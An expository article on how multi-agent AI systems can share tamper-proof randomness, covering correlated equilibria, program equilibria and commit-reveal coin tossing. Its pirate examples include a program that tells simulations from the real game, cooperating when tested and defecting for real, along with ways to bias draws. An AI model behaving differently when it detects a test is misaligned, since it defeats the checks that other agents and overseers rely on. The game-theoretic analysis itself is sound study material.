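# How multi-agent AI systems could share randomness that no participant can manipulate

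## What is shared randomness for, and what counts as manipulating it?

Shared randomness is a random value that several agents learn and can all act on, such as the result of a public lottery or the coin toss before a football match. People have used dice for this purpose since about 3000 BCE, according to *SoK*, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau's survey of protocols that produce public random values. The modern uses it lists include lotteries, electronic voting and choosing which computer in a network acts next. AI agents, meaning programs that pick actions on behalf of a person or a firm, can also use shared randomness to coordinate with agents that serve somebody else. Game theorists study what agents can achieve by acting on a common draw, and cryptographers study how parties who distrust one another can make the draw.

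Suppose two agents with different owners both want a machine that can run only one job tonight. If both start, both jobs crash. They could fight over it, for example by flooding the queue or pestering the administrator. Say agent A would win this fight with probability 0.6, agent B would win otherwise, and fighting wastes a fifth of the night's value. If the whole night is worth 1, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.32. Instead, they could divide the chance of getting the machine by drawing a lottery with the same odds. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, so both do better. This works for any odds and any positive amount of waste, because the lottery gives each agent the same chance of winning without the waste.

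The bargain works only if neither agent can rig the draw and, separately, the loser stays away from the machine afterwards.

### Equilibria, coins and private advice

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, and it may involve chance. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

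*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) describes a game similar to the quarrel over the machine. Two drivers reach an intersection. A driver who crosses alone gets 1, a driver who stays gets 0, and if both cross they crash and each gets −100. The game has two equilibria without chance, in which one driver crosses and the other stays, but the drivers have no way to know which of the two to play. In a third equilibrium, each driver crosses with probability 1/101. Each driver's average payoff is then 0, and about 98% of the time nobody moves. If the drivers instead let a coin they can both see decide who crosses, each gets ½ on average. No scheme can do better in total, since the two payoffs never add to more than 1.

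So for a plain fight over one indivisible thing, a coin in full view is all the agents need. Matters change when both giving way is worth something. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which each player either chickens out (C) or dares (D). Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
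|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

(C, C) gives each player 4, but it is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by switching to D. The two equilibria without chance are (D, C) and (C, D), which give one player 5 and the other 1. In the third equilibrium, each player tosses a private coin to choose between C and D. Against an opponent who does that, C earns ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5 and D earns ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5, so neither player has a reason to change. The payoff is so low because the two private coins produce (D, D), where both players get 0, a quarter of the time.

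A public signal, which is shared randomness that every participant sees in full, removes the collisions. If one coin toss picks between (D, C) and (C, D), each player's expected payoff is ½·5 + ½·1 = 3. Neither player wants to deviate after the toss, because the player chosen to dare already gets 5, and the other gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring.

Players can do better still if each sees only part of the draw. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let players act on outside events that each might observe only partly. In one of his examples, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether A came up, and player 2 learns only whether C did. Each player then earns 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium of the same game. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review also titled *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*,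 point out that Aumann was mainly interested in random events whose odds people disagree on, such as horse races. The name "correlated equilibrium" came from Rosenthal, also in 1974.

Theorists now usually describe the idea with a mediator, a trusted party that draws the joint action and privately tells each player its own part. Nothing is lost in this retelling, because a mediator who simply recommends actions can reproduce every outcome that any partly visible device could bring about. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the mediator draws the joint action $a$, write $a_i$ for player $i$'s part and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff. Then $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative action $b_i$,

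$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

The left side is what player $i$ earns by following its recommendation $a_i$, weighted by the probability of each set of recommendations the others may have received along with it. The right side is what it would earn by playing $b_i$ instead, with the same weights. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so a player's own recommendation gives it no information about the others'.

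In Chicken, suppose the mediator draws (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with probability ⅓ each and never draws (D, D). A player told to play D knows that the other was told to play C, so obeying earns 5 and switching would earn 4. For a player told to play C, the other is equally likely to have been told C or D, so obeying earns an expected ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5, and switching to D earns ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5. That player is indifferent, so the inequality holds with equality. Each player's expected payoff is ⅓·(4 + 1 + 5) = 3⅓.

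A row player who hears C will follow it only if (C, D) is at least as likely as (C, C), and a column player who hears C will follow it only if (D, C) is at least as likely as (C, C). The mediator therefore can't draw (C, C) more than a third of the time, and at exactly a third both players are indifferent after hearing C. Since (C, C) has the largest total payoff, the highest combined payoff in any correlated equilibrium of this game is 3⅓ each.

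The advice needs to stay private. If the mediator announced the whole draw and it was (C, C), each player would know that the other was about to yield, and each would want to dare. Once all players have seen the same signal, none has information that the others lack, so they are back in the original game, where only a Nash equilibrium is stable. A public signal can only pick among Nash equilibria, so its payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs. In Chicken, such an average gives the two players at most 6 in total, compared with 6⅔ for private advice. A traffic light is an odd example of private advice, although *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* presents it as one. Each driver sees only one lamp, but a driver who sees green can infer that the other lamp is red, so the signal is effectively public.

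When three or more agents randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium almost always does better. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) proves this for games without exact coincidences among the payoffs. When each agent has two actions, the proof works by counting. With $n$ agents there are at most $2n$ incentive inequalities, so by a standard fact about linear programs, a corner of the set of correlated equilibria puts positive probability on at most $2n + 1$ joint actions. If all $n$ agents randomize independently, all $2^n$ joint actions occur. For three agents that is eight, one more than a corner allows. Barring ties, any goal that is linear in the probabilities, such as total payoff, reaches its maximum only at a corner, so the independent equilibrium can be improved. The better equilibrium might itself be a Nash equilibrium with less randomness,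 so the theorem doesn't show that the agents need private advice in particular.

In some games, correlation adds nothing. Forges and Ray mention two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and some standard models of competing firms in which the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

Laboratory subjects tend to follow a mediator's advice when it is worth following. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, which Forges and Ray review, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Bone and colleagues gave subjects private advice in a version of Chicken where it was equally rewarding to obey either recommendation. Subjects still obeyed advice to yield more often (75% of the time) than advice to dare (65%).

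### Drawing a lottery and honouring it

In the machine example, B prefers the lottery (0.4) to the fight (0.32) before the draw. Once B loses, honouring the result gives it nothing, while starting the fight still gives it 0.32. B has this reason to fight even if nobody manipulated the draw, so preventing manipulation doesn't remove it.

At the intersection, a driver who loses the toss and crosses anyway will crash, so the result is self-enforcing. Correlated equilibria are self-enforcing by definition, which is much of their appeal. As Rudov and colleagues put it, a mediator can get agents to follow the advice without external enforcement. When the result is not self-enforcing, the system needs some other way to make the loser comply. The machine's scheduler might accept only the winner's job, or both agents might put down a deposit that the loser forfeits by interfering.

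Binding agreements can also reach outcomes that no advice could. Moulin and Vial gave this example in 1978:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (top, left), which gives each player 3. A lottery that puts ⅓ on each cell of the diagonal gives each player an average of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. The lottery fails if the players are free to ignore its result, because a column player told to play middle expects 2 and could get 4 by playing left. But suppose each player must decide before the draw whether to commit to following the result. If the other player has committed, staying out yields at most 8/3, so committing is better. Game theorists call this lottery a coarse correlated equilibrium. It gives both players more than any correlated equilibrium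 does, but someone has to enforce their commitments.

People seem wary of such deals. Georgalos and colleagues offered a lottery of this type to pairs of laboratory subjects, and fewer than 10% of the pairs accepted, although about 70% of subjects accepted a lottery that mimicked it as an individual choice. Forges and Ray suggest that the subjects may have disliked failing to "win" in two outcomes out of three. Their review also covers an experiment by Anbarci and colleagues, in which subjects followed recommendations less often as the gap between the two players' payoffs grew. These were human subjects playing for modest stakes, but the results fit the worry that advice is least effective when one side has the most to lose by following it.

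Cryptography can govern the messages that agents exchange before they act, but Dodis and colleagues stress that it can't enforce honest behaviour in the game itself. A player can still choose its final move after everyone has caught it cheating.

### What a draw has to guarantee

A draw can go wrong in several ways even if every loser accepts the result. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026) lists four things somebody might want to verify about a public random value: that it came from a correct run of the procedure, that it has the right distribution even under attack, that nobody could predict it before a given time, and that everybody gets the same value. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), another survey of such protocols, adds availability, which means that no cheater can prevent a new value from appearing. Private advice also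 requires secrecy.

| Property | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | Choosing a contribution to suit those already on the table; grinding, which is trying many inputs, keys or runs and keeping the one with the best outcome |
| Unpredictable until needed | Working out the value early and acting on it before the others can |
| Sure to arrive | Aborting, which is to stop sending messages before the end; withholding a contribution after seeing what it would produce |
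| Checkable afterwards | Reporting a false result, or different results to different agents |
| Private, where the game requires it | Reading another agent's advice, or passing it on |

Bias measures how far a cheater can move the probability of an outcome from its honest value. If a cheater makes a fair coin come up heads with probability 0.6, the bias is 0.1. Cryptographers usually want the bias to be negligible, meaning that as the security parameter $\lambda$ (roughly, the key length) grows, the bias eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every positive constant $c$. Raikwar and Gligoroski apply this standard to each bit, requiring that an adversary who knows all earlier values guess any given bit of the next one correctly with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount.

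Choi and colleagues set a stricter test. They call a protocol unbiasable only if the adversary itself can't tell the output of a run it took part in from the output of a wholly honest run. The test is applied to the adversary because a cheater may hold a secret that outsiders lack. Their survey describes an operator who encrypts a counter under a secret key and publishes the result at each interval. The values will pass any practical statistical test, but the operator knows all of them in advance. An agent checking for cheating will therefore learn little from past outputs and has to know how the values were generated.

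Predicting a shared random value can do harm even when nobody can change it. Forges and Ray retell an example from Myerson in which player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in". After "in", both players choose simultaneously. If their choices match, one player gets 7 and the other gets 2, and which player gets 7 depends on the choice they matched on. If their choices don't match, both get nothing. When a fair public coin tossed between the two stages determines which choice they both make, entering gives each player 4.5 on average, so player 1 enters. If player 1 can predict the coin, it enters only when the coin will favour it. This raises its average to 5 and cuts player 2's to 2.5, even though the coin is still fair.

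Partial foresight can be enough. Choi and colleagues therefore define unpredictability for any property of the value. If the output $\Omega$ has $\ell$ bits and the adversary names a set $Y$ of possible values, then before the deadline

$$\Pr[\Omega \in Y] \;\le\; \frac{|Y|}{2^{\ell}} + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

If $Y$ is the set of all values whose first bit is 1, the bound is about ½. An agent who could beat this bound would know only one bit out of perhaps 256, but that bit decides the outcome when two agents use it to settle a dispute.

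Researchers disagree about how to classify a draw that never finishes. *Winning the Caucus Race* (2018) treats liveness, the guarantee of a result, as separate from bias, so a protocol can be unbiased and still fail to produce a result. Choi and colleagues consider a protocol biasable if a participant can halt it, because an honest run always ends with a value. Which view fits depends on what the agents do after a failed draw. If they leave the machine idle, quitting is only a nuisance, but if they draw again, a participant can tilt the odds by quitting whenever it is about to lose.

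Checking the randomness afterwards is also harder than it sounds. In 2009 the city of Takoma Park, Maryland, used financial prices as the source of randomness for auditing its municipal election, and the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices from those in the official computation. The discrepancy may well have been harmless, but Onofri and colleagues observe that if a verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can, with almost no effort, try many near-identical price histories until one gives a favorable result. They also note that when participants supply the randomness, no transcript can show that a contribution was random, since an agent that always submits 7 leaves the same sort of record as one that happened to draw it.

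Keeping the advice private makes the draw harder to check. If the agents publish the whole draw for inspection before they act, the private advice becomes a public signal and the extra third of a point in Chicken disappears. They need a draw in which each agent can trust its own part without seeing anyone else's, and cryptographers have protocols that let the players replace the mediator themselves.

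### Kinds of cheater and three basic tools

Whether a protocol is secure depends on what its designer assumes a cheater can do. The mildest cheater in the literature, called fail-stop, follows the rules until it chooses to abort. From outside, it looks the same as an agent whose connection has dropped. As Chung, Guo and colleagues recall in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, a fully fair coin toss between two parties is impossible even against this cheater.

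In *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation* (Lindell, 2003), a malicious cheater may deviate from the protocol in any way. It can send malformed messages, tell different agents different things, or deliberately choose its supposedly random contribution. The only restriction is normally that its computing power is bounded, so it can't break the cryptography.

A cheater can sometimes control a shared random value by waiting for the other participants' messages. Suppose three agents each announce a digit and use the last digit of the sum as their shared random value. If all three announce at the same instant, one honest agent is enough to make the result uniform. But messages take time to travel, so one agent may be able to see the other two digits before announcing its own. If those digits are 3 and 9, it can announce 8 to make the result 0, or 9 to make it 1.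 Choi and colleagues use the general form of this attack to show that a single cheater can manipulate simple addition when messages can be late. The waiting agent is the last mover, the participant who can compute the outcome before deciding whether or how to complete it.

Participants may also cheat together as a coalition, which can be a single operator behind several identities. Many protocols are safe only while most participants are honest. Cohen and Lindell (2016) note in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that without an honest majority, neither fairness nor a guaranteed result is always possible. *Game Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds* argues that an honest majority is not a reasonable assumption where pseudonyms are easy to create. This applies to software agents, since an operator who can run one copy of a program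 can usually run many. The timing of corruption also matters. A static adversary picks its accomplices before the protocol begins, while an adaptive one can wait to see which participants have become important and corrupt those.

Protocol designers use a few standard tools against these cheaters. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash quickly, but nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an unknown input from its hash if the input was drawn from a large set. The set must be large because otherwise others could try every possible input. If an agent publishes the hash of its coin toss, the others can hash "heads" and "tails" themselves and see which one matches.

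A commitment is a message that hides a value its sender can later reveal but can't change. Cryptographers call these two properties hiding and binding. To commit to a coin toss, an agent can add a long random string to the result and publish the hash of the two together. It later opens the commitment by revealing both, and the others recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Winning the Caucus Race* explains that when every participant commits before anyone reveals, hiding keeps the result unpredictable and binding stops participants from changing their contributions in response to the others'. Neither property forces an agent to reveal its value.

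An agent creates a digital signature for a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message came from the holder of that secret key and hasn't been altered since. Signatures also make some kinds of cheating provable. If an agent sends A one signed commitment and B a different one, A and B can prove it by comparing the two messages. But a signature only identifies the key that made it, so signatures can't show that fifty keys belong to fifty different operators.

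## What do agents lose if they have only private randomness?

Agents could avoid having to protect a common draw by each tossing coins that nobody else sees. In some games they lose nothing by doing this, but in others they lose most of what they could have won, or a way of cooperating that a common draw would have allowed.

### Three teammates against one opponent

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) measures the loss for a team of three against a single opponent, called the Devil. All four players say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and the team wins only if all four choices match. The teammates can agree on a plan beforehand. The Devil knows the plan but doesn't see the team's dice. Each die is a random number between 0 and 1 that one or more teammates can read.

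Because the Devil knows the plan, he calls whichever side the team is less likely to agree on. In each arrangement below, the best plan makes all-heads and all-tails equally likely, so the team wins half the times its members agree.

| Who shares a die | Chance that the team agrees | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Two of the three | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each pair (three dice in all) | about 0.556 | about 0.278 |
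| All three | 1 | 1/2 |

It isn't obvious that a die for each pair can beat 1/4. In one natural plan, each teammate adds its two numbers and says heads if the sum is at most 1, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if no die is above ½ (probability 1/8), or if exactly one is and adding it to either of the others gives at most 1 (another 1/8). All tails is equally likely by symmetry, so this plan wins 1/4 of the time, not 1/6 as Brice and colleagues state. The team does just as well if two members follow the die they share and the third tosses a coin.

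The best plan uses a threshold $\alpha$. Each teammate says heads if both of its dice are above $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads only when all three dice are above $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^3$. All three say tails when at least two dice are at or below $\alpha$. A single low die isn't enough, because one teammate doesn't see it and says heads. The probability of all tails is therefore $3\alpha^2(1-\alpha)+\alpha^3 = 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. Setting the two probabilities equal gives

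$$\alpha^3 - 3\alpha + 1 = 0,$$

so $\alpha \approx 0.3473$ and each probability is about 0.2781. The team now disagrees only when exactly one die is low, which happens about 44% of the time. To prove that nothing does better, Brice and colleagues first show that the team loses nothing by cutting each die's range at a single point. They then use an automated solver to find the best plan of that kind.

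Pairwise dice help less as the team grows. With four teammates and a die for every pair, the team does best by splitting into two pairs that each follow one die, and it wins 1/4 of the time. Brice and colleagues conjecture that splitting into pairs is always best, with one group of three using the threshold plan if the team has an odd number of members. They have checked this for teams of up to seven. Six teammates therefore win 1/8 of the time, even with fifteen dice. They would win 1/2 of the time with a single die that all six can read, and 1/64 of the time with private coins.

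All of this depends on the Devil not seeing the dice before he moves. If all three teammates follow one die and he can see it too, he calls the opposite side and always wins. More generally, a die that the Devil can see doesn't help the team. For any plan that uses such a die, some value gives the team its best result after the Devil responds, and the team could do at least as well by always playing as if that value had come up. The public coin that helped the two drivers at the intersection would therefore help here only if the Devil had to commit to his choice before the coin landed.

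### Programs that read each other's code

Agents with conflicting interests have another way to coordinate if they can read each other's code, because each can make its action depend on what the other's program would do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other players' programs as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning no player can gain by submitting a different program.

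The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and if one player submits a different program instead, the other's CliqueBot defects.

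Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria in 2004. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), it says that, with suitable limits on which programs players may submit, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, provided each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, the minimax payoff is 1, so programs can sustain mutual yielding at 4 each, compared with 3⅓ each in the best correlated equilibrium.

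Tennenholtz's programs need no shared randomness, but they are fragile. If two people write CliqueBot independently and one names a variable differently, the two programs defect against each other. It is more robust for each program to run the other and respond to what it does. But as Duclaux and colleagues note, two programs that simply simulate each other can run forever. Oesterheld (2019) solves this for two players with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Eventually one of the nested copies cooperates outright, which ends the simulation.

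With three players, the chain of runs becomes a tree. If each program runs both of the others with probability $1-\varepsilon$, it starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new runs on average, which is more than one whenever $\varepsilon$ is below ½. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the programs then halt with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1/9 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### How a shared sequence sets the depth

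Cooper and colleagues avoid the runaway tree of simulations by fixing the simulation depth in advance. Their correlated epsilon-grounded program receives the other programs, a private random sequence, and a shared random sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ of numbers between 0 and 1. It also contains a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on the history of earlier rounds.

1. It finds the first number in the shared sequence that is below $\varepsilon$, and lets $T$ be the number of entries before it.
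2. If $T = 0$, it plays its policy's opening move and stops.
3. Otherwise it builds a history of $T$ rounds. For round $t$, it runs every program, including a copy of itself, on the shared sequence with the first $T+1-t$ numbers removed.
4. It applies its policy to this history and plays the result.

Removing numbers from the front brings the first small number closer, so a program that runs in simulated round $t$ has only $t-1$ entries before it. Each layer of simulation is therefore shallower than the last, and the tree can't be deeper than $T$. Since $T$ is finite with probability 1, the programs halt. However, they repeat much of their work, and their expected running time can be infinite unless they store the results of earlier runs. With storage, $n$ players need at most $nT$ different simulations.

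The scheme is equivalent to playing an imaginary repeated game and using its last round as the real one. A program can't distinguish a shortened sequence from a full one, so it can't behave well in simulations and defect only in the real game. If a program reads its private random sequence during a simulation, the simulator records a special mark instead of the program's action, and a policy can punish the mark.

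In the paper's example of this punishment, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate (C), defect (D) or hire a lawyer (L). If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. One lawyer is useless against a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, they can force an equal split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third does. Each pirate's program follows the policy "play C if every earlier action was C, and otherwise play L".

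Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and suppose the shared sequence begins 0.71, 0.43, 0.06. The third number is the first below 0.1, so $T = 2$. If all the programs follow the policy, every simulated action is C, and all three cooperate in the real game. Now suppose pirate 1 submits a program that plays C if the first number it receives is below 0.1 and D otherwise.

| | Sequence received | Program 1 | Programs 2 and 3 |
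|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated round 1 | 0.06, … | C | C |
| Simulated round 2 | 0.43, 0.06, … | D | C |
| Real game | 0.71, 0.43, 0.06, … | D | L |

Programs 2 and 3 both find the defection in round 2, so both hire lawyers and pirate 1 ends up with 9 pieces instead of 10. Pirate 1 would have gained only if the real game had come right after round 1, before the others could observe a defection. That has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and would earn it 4 extra pieces. With probability 0.81, the real game comes later and pirate 1 loses a piece. On average, pirate 1 loses 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 pieces by cheating.

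The same calculation works for a first defection in any round. If the imaginary game reaches that round, the real game falls on it with probability $\varepsilon$ and comes later with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The expected gain from defecting is $4\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero or negative if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/5.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, in every game, correlated epsilon-grounded programs can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that a joint lottery over actions can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. This folk theorem covers even payoffs that players can't produce by randomizing independently. The equilibrium also holds despite differences in coding style, because the programs respond only to what other programs do.

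### The same programs without a shared sequence

If each program instead has its own private sequence, the programs still halt, because each simulator passes its own shortened sequence to the programs it runs. But the real programs are then at different depths, so they no longer detect the same defections at the same time. This matters to the pirates because a single lawyer achieves nothing.

Cooper and colleagues give a cheat that exploits this. Pirate 1's program looks at the number just after the first small one and defects if it is below ¾. No simulation removes that number, so any one simulator sees pirate 1 either defect in every round or cooperate in every round. Programs 2 and 3 use different sequences, so each detects a defection with a probability of at most ¾, independently of the other. Even in the limit where each reaches that ¾, both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. In the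 other 7/16, pirate 1 gets 14 when its real run defects and 10 when it doesn't, an average of 13. Overall it expects

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\cdot 13 = 10.75,$$

which is more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof uses the depth of a run, which is the number of layers of simulation it contains. A program can respond to another's defection only if its own run is deeper than the run in which the other starts to defect.

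Let $d$ be the largest depth that program 1 reaches with probability at least ¾, and let pirate 1 defect whenever its run is at least that deep. Defecting in return doesn't deter pirate 1, since it would still average at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. Punishment by lawyers needs both of the other pirates, so even if program 3 always detects the cheat, program 2 must detect it often enough to make it unprofitable. If program 2 detects it with probability $s$, this requires $4\cdot\tfrac34(1-s) - s \le 0$, so $s$ is at least ¾, and program 2 must reach depth $d+1$ at least ¾ of the time. But then pirate 2 can try the same cheat at depth $d+1$, and to deter it program 1 must reach depth $d+2$ at least ¾ of the time. This contradicts the choice of $d$ as the largest depth.

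The result applies to programs that use other programs only by running them, and it excludes threats to loop forever. CliqueBots can still sustain cooperation among the pirates, so with only private randomness, these agents lose cooperation that doesn't depend on identical code. They keep even that in some games where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action, because it then makes no difference whether two punishers act at the same time. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with private sequences alone, although it covers only payoffs that players can produce by acting independently.

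### If somebody can foresee or skew the sequence

These theorems assume that the shared sequence is uniform and independent of the programs. Cooper and colleagues suggest how the programs' owners could produce one themselves. Each owner puts a random string of $k$ bits in its program. The programs combine the strings with XOR, so each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the strings have a 1 in that position. They then expand the result into a long sequence. As with the agents who added their digits, the method is safe only if nobody chooses a string in response to the others.

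The paper acknowledges one weakness in this construction. A finite string allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a deepest possible round, and a program that recognised that round could defect knowing that it was not in a simulation. The potential gain from defecting approaches zero as $k$ grows. The paper doesn't analyse what happens if an owner sees the other strings before submitting its program, but this can be inferred from the pirates' game.

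Suppose pirate 1 submits last and can work out that the sequence will begin 0.71, 0.43, 0.06. It can write a program that uses this sequence to tell the real game from a simulation, defecting on exactly this sequence and cooperating on every other. The other programs test it only on shortened sequences, where it cooperates, so they cooperate too. Pirate 1 takes 14 pieces and the others get nothing.

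Now suppose pirate 1 must submit its program before it learns anything about the sequence, but has some way to skew the draw. If the first number is below $\varepsilon$, no program simulates anything, so a program that always defects gains 4 pieces. Otherwise the others catch it and it loses 1 piece. It profits on average if the probability that the first number is below $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a bias of slightly more than 0.1 is enough. Being able to cancel an unwelcome draw twice is also enough, since the chance that at least one of three draws starts with a number below 0.1 is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, pirate 1 needs more bias to profit, but the simulations are longer. Their average depth is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 9 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 99 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

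Fixing every program before anyone reveals a string would stop the late submitter. But if the strings are part of the code, any program could still detect that it is in a simulation by combining them while it runs and checking whether the result matches the sequence it received. To prevent this, each simulator would have to replace the strings as well as shorten the sequence.

### Simulating an agent that has private dice

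In the pirates' game, a program could punish another for using private dice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a game without that protection. One player, Alice, can give up some of her payoff to simulate a robot that acts for the other player, Bob. She learns the action the robot will take if its dice are predictable, but only the probability of each action if they are not. If the robot were a language model with unpredictable dice, she would know how likely each answer is but could not reproduce its next one, as she could if the dice were predictable.

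In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses $100,000. Without simulation, Bob always prefers a robot that defects, so Alice refuses.

Suppose Alice can pay 2 to simulate Bob's robot and learn what it will do. An earlier paper by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that this option makes both players better off, here and in any game where both would gain if Bob could commit to an action. Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because she would then be tempted to save the fee and lend without simulating. With these payoffs, she simulates 80% of the time and otherwise lends without doing so, while Bob's robot defects 2% of the time. On average, Alice gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20.

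If the robot's dice are unpredictable, the arrangement fails. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still lend after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate until she is indifferent between lending and refusing, which happens when $20c - 100(1-c) = 0$, where $c$ is the rate of cooperation, so $c = 5/6$. Alice has already spent the fee by the time she decides, so it doesn't affect her choice. But a loan worth nothing on average can't repay the fee, so she has no reason to simulate in the first place, and the only equilibrium is again for her to refuse. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that simulation of this kind never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own and never picks a response when another would be better for both.

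Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also choose to trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Alice switches from full to partial trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob loses from that switch, so he doesn't lower the rate any further. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which more than covers a simulation fee of 2. Both players then profit in an equilibrium where Bob mostly submits the 88% robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. Simulation can also help when the players have to agree on a joint venture before the question of trust arises, though Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is computationally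 hard.

Private randomness protects an agent when another player could use a correct prediction against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a robot that picks each action with probability ⅓ loses every time to an opponent who can predict its random choices, but an opponent who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case where this protection makes cooperation possible. Bob must keep his profits from a deal with Alice in a password-protected account. He won't make the deal if Alice can predict his robot's random choices, because she could then predict the password and take the money. If she can't predict them, he can choose the password at random and the deal can go ahead.

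An agent can be in both situations at once, trying to earn a partner's trust while keeping a secret from it. These results suggest that it should use separate sources of randomness. For choices that affect the partner, it could use a source that the partner can replay, and for its passwords and keys, a private one.

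## Does committing first and revealing later give a fair coin?

The owners of the pirates' programs could produce a safe random sequence only if nobody chose a string in response to the others'. The usual way to ensure this is commit-reveal, in which all participants commit to values before anyone opens a commitment, then combine the opened values. But the last participant to open already knows the result, and may refuse to open their commitment if they dislike it.

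### A coin toss by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a couple, Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then have Alice tell him that he lost. With a hash function $H$, they can proceed like this:

1. Alice tosses a coin to get a bit $a$, which is 0 or 1, and draws a random string $r$ of 256 bits. She sends Bob the commitment $c = H(a \,\|\, r)$, the hash of the bit followed by the string.
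2. Bob tosses a coin of his own and sends Alice the resulting bit $b$.
3. Alice sends Bob $a$ and $r$.
4. Bob hashes them and checks that he gets $c$. Alice wins if $a = b$, and Bob wins otherwise.

Alice and Bob each need to trust only their own coin. A cheating Alice has to fix $a$ before she sees $b$, so an honest Bob matches it half the time. A cheating Bob has to pick $b$ while $a$ is still secret, so he also matches an honest Alice half the time.

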